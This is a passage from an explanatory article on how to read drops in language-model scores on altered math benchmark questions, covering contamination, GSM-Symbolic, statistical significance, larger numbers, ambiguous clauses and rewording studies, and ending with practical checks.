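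Even a new competition may contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems already online, although most were easy. The strongest models also now score close to the maximum on these tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on the same project, lists a score of 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on both AIME 2026 and HMMT's February 2026 round. Such competitions are therefore now mainly useful for testing smaller models and new training methods.

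Unfinished answers can produce a drop in score that looks like contamination. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model that scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on those from 2025. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems but on only 11 of the 30 new ones, and it got all 11 right. The paper attributes the drop to unfinished reasoning rather than worse reasoning. But the model could have failed to finish because the new problems were harder or because it had no remembered solution to guide it.

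The paper also looks for memorisation in the unfinished responses. On old problems, 6.6% of these responses still contained the right answer, while none of the 19 on new problems did. But at a rate of 6.6%, a set of 19 responses would contain no right answer about 27% of the time, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

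## Reading a lower score on reworded or altered questions

Researchers can alter the questions in an old test instead of writing a new one. If a model solves the original question but fails the altered version, the change seems to be responsible. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this method in *GSM-Symbolic* to argue that language models match patterns from their training data and do not really reason. People still cite the paper in debates about current models, but its scores come from models available in 2024.

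### Templates from 100 old questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set and made each into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants in 50 sets of 100. The researchers tested 25 models, with eight worked examples at the start of every prompt.

One original question describes 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. One of its variants changes these numbers to 238, 71, 47 and 30. For both questions, the solver adds the three known groups and subtracts the sum from the total, which gives 14 bouncy balls in the original and 90 in the variant.

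In another test, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model (2024 scores) | Original questions | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
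|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. They also suggest that some of the original questions may have been in that data.

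They also made some questions longer by adding relevant clauses. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one extra clause and to 44.8% with two, while o1-preview's stayed between 92% and 96%. When they fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, its score on new questions of that kind rose slightly, but its score on questions with two extra clauses fell. They infer that more training data will not improve reasoning, but one small model and 50 training templates are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

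### How much variation to expect from chance

Chance alone can explain why a model's score varied so much among the 50 sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. A model with an 82% chance of answering any question correctly would typically show a gap of about 17 points across 50 sets of 100 questions.

Chance also affects the drop from originals to variants. The researchers' significance test treated the score on the original questions as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. When the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* allowed for the sampling error in that score, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

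Two of those four significant results are also doubtful because of a probable copying error in the published table, which gives five models exactly the same score on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions. Among these five, Gemma 7B appears to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama 3 8B appears to rise from 61.0% to 74.6%. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Gemma 7B hardly changed (48.0% to 47.7%) and Llama 3 8B fell (55.0% to 47.4%).

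In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the blog post's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who understands a question should still solve it after the names change, so any resulting variation in scores is evidence against true reasoning. This standard is reasonable for changed names but too strict for changed numbers, because someone who understands the method can still add incorrectly.

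### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 separate questions

Variants of one question, like repeated attempts at one problem, are not independent results. A model that doesn't know how to apply a discount will probably fail all 50 variants of a discount question. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this with a mixed model, a type of statistical model that includes a separate term for each original question:

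log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + adjustment for the question + effect of being a variant

The adjustment allows each of the 100 questions to be easier or harder than average for the language model under test. The last term then measures the difference between the originals and their own variants. To see how much this difference depended on the choice of questions, the researchers drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model and counted a drop as significant if fewer than 2.5% of the usable results showed an increase.

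The comparison covered 20 open-weight models from the set of 25. Scores fell for 19 of them, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, but the drop was statistically significant for only eight. An earlier way of fitting the same statistical model had found ten, so whether the borderline drops count as significant depends on the fitting method. With 20 separate tests, about one should appear significant by chance even if no language model is affected. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

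This doesn't show that the other models were unaffected. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score fell by 7.1 points, which was not statistically significant, but a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a real drop of that size. Nearly every model's score fell, which also suggests a real effect, but because all the models answered the same originals, the same pattern would appear if those originals were slightly easier than their variants.

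### Larger numbers in the variants

The original questions do seem to have been easier in one respect, because their numbers were smaller. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers among the variants but judged that the range of numbers had not increased significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of questions. They found that the share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants, a far larger gap than chance would produce.

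They then gave each question a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. Making a number ten times larger adds 1 to the load. The original toy question has a load of 5.1 (1.8 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 1.0, with rounding), and the variant with 238 toys has 7.4. Adding this measure to the mixed model shows whether the variants are still harder than originals with the same digit load.

The table gives the results for the eight models with significant drops. An odds ratio below 1 means the model has lower odds of solving a variant than its original.

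| Model | Originals → variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio at equal digit load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% → 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% → 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% → 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
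| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% → 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% → 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Controlling for digit load made four of the eight drops non-significant, but this does not mean that larger numbers fully explain those four. On the log-odds scale, larger numbers account for about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, but only about a fifth for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B Instruct. The two Gemma drops were already close to the significance threshold, so a small reduction made them non-significant.

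Small differences in arithmetic accuracy can still matter because errors accumulate over several steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants, which they took as evidence that arithmetic was not the problem. But if a solution has four independent steps and any error makes the answer wrong, those rates give 95.7% and 93.4% correct answers, a drop of about 2 points. ICLR Blogposts similarly estimated that the larger numbers in the toy template lowered Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%.

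Whether such errors count as failures of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. The blog post counts translating a story into operations as reasoning, but not carrying out those operations. A single answer can contain both kinds of error. On the variant with 238 toys, Mistral 7B Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from that sum, got a negative number and wrote that the problem contained an error.

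### What other prompts revealed

Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models four other versions of the prompt. One reworded the worked examples, and another divided each solution into the given quantities, the quantity to find and the calculation. The other two asked for a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of these prompts.

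The result is clearest for Phi-2. Its drop in score remained significant with both prompts in ordinary language and disappeared with both code prompts. With the simpler code prompt, it scored 66.6% on the variants, compared with 39.7% when it did the arithmetic itself. Its score on the originals hardly changed (63.0%, compared with 60.0%). Phi-2 could evidently work out which operations most of the variants needed but often made arithmetic mistakes.

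Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral are more likely to have relied on familiar patterns, because larger numbers did not explain their drops. But when Gemma 2 9B was prompted to list the given quantities first, it scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the variants. It could already solve many of the variants it first failed, and listing the quantities helped it do so more reliably, so its earlier drop looks more like a result of the prompt than a missing skill.

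The other diagnoses are weaker. Długosz and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2B has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because its drop disappeared when the prompt listed the quantities. But its score on the variants rose only from 12.0% to 14.5%, while its score on the originals fell from 19.0% to 12.0%. Llama 3 8B's drop was also no longer significant with the two prompts in ordinary language, but the model often returned an empty answer to those prompts, and its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% or less. If a drop disappears because the model now fails both versions, we learn little about what caused the drop.

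### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

The irrelevant-clause test produced much larger drops, and statistical uncertainty can't explain them. In an ICLR Blogposts analysis, every model did significantly worse with the added clause than on the original questions. A better objection is that some clauses might reasonably affect the answer. People usually have a reason for mentioning that five kiwis are small, so a reader could take the remark as a hint to leave them out of the count.

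Some of the wrong answers in the published examples cannot be excused this way. One question asks what Liam should pay now and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview clearly misread it and calculated last year's prices. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and both OpenAI models compared only the items that would be left. That answer is also wrong on a strict reading, but the mistake is easier to understand.

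A replication in March 2026 tried to separate misleading clauses from ambiguous ones. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its irrelevant-clause questions, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 1,000 of the variants, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. For example, it accepted a bulk discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors in a question about a smaller purchase. It rejected a clause saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the total.

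When GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions with all 945 clauses included, the large drops from 2024 appeared again. With only the 117 clearly irrelevant clauses, each model's score fell by at most 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. Progress since 2024 can't explain the difference, because the GPT-4o version tested was current when the original paper appeared.

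This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original effect, but it has limits:

- A language model wrote the clauses, and they may differ from Apple's.
- At a score of about 95%, 117 questions give a standard error of 2 points. The result rules out a drop of 30 points, but not one of 2 or 3.
- A second automatic auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. The two auditors' agreement was weak (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection.
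- Both auditors were language models. They may have rejected clauses that tend to mislead language models along with those that are ambiguous to people, which would make the remaining questions too easy.

Human readers could address the last problem by judging the clauses without seeing any model's answers.

### Rewording changes answers in both directions

A change of wording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They used 500 problems from each of three tests: GSM8K, the harder problems in MATH, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. One language model wrote the rewordings, and a second discarded those that changed the correct answer, leaving an average of about 20 per problem. A third graded the responses.

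Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of the GSM8K problems. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording but only 38.2% in every wording. A single wrong answer excludes a problem from the 38.2%, so that figure can be much lower than the average score on reworded problems. A model that gets each of 21 wordings right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 21 right on only 34% of problems (0.95²¹), so occasional errors are enough to produce a range this wide.

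Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more answers than they gain, while weak models often do the reverse. Much of this is unavoidable, because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points and one that starts at 9% can lose at most 9.

Their comparison of types of change is more informative. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when blank space was added. Blank space can't make a problem harder to reason about, so some loss of this kind probably reflects general instability. Only the loss beyond that level needs to be explained by the wording.

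Some rewordings may also have been faulty, since no person checked them. In one example, which the paper prints in shortened form, the reworded problem asks several questions about the thickness of four books, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. The printed part contains none of the measurements, and if the full version also left them out, its reply was correct. When different models wrote, checked and graded the rewordings, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to 34.0%, though the ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed.

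In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each, then tested 34 models on six benchmarks. On average, the models gave more than one answer across the six versions of a question for 15% to 30% of questions. Most models had lower average scores on the paraphrases. On MMLU, scores fell for 28 models, rose for one and stayed within the normal range for paraphrased versions for five. The models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark.

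So the original wording may inflate most models' scores without changing which model scores best. Contamination is a possible reason. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models tended to drop on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not significant. The paraphrases may also explain part of the drop. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is difficult with a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" without changing its meaning. The models also had to answer at once, without a chain of thought, so these results are weaker evidence about written reasoning than those on GSM8K.

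Stronger models seem to handle altered text better. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 14 kinds of alteration to AIME 2024 problems. The leading commercial models were resilient, while the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models fell by up to 55% on average. Golikov and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to standard text formatting. Memorised AIME problems could also contribute.

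### Checks before blaming reasoning

A reader can test most of the other explanations for a drop with a few checks:

- **Count changes in both directions.** Suppose a model falls by 8 points on 100 questions. If it lost eight answers and gained none, chance would produce so uneven a split less than 1% of the time. If it lost 12 and gained four, the figure is about 8%.
- **Count original questions, not variants.** Fifty versions of one question show how stable a model is on that question, but they say little about others.
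- **Compare the difficulty.** The altered questions should have numbers of similar size and need the same number of steps. People should do equally well on both versions.
- **Have people check the answers.** Each altered question should still have one defensible answer and contain everything needed to find it.
- **Change the prompt and supply a calculator.** If either removes the drop by raising the score on the altered questions, the model probably had the method all along.
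- **Include a meaningless change.** The loss from extra blank space shows how many answers change for no good reason.
- **Check which models took the test.** A result from 2024 is weak evidence about a current model.

If the drop remains after these checks, it is good evidence that the model tested depends on familiar wording or numbers. To tell whether fine-tuning caused that dependence, readers also need the base model's scores on both versions of the questions, since the drop may have existed before fine-tuning.
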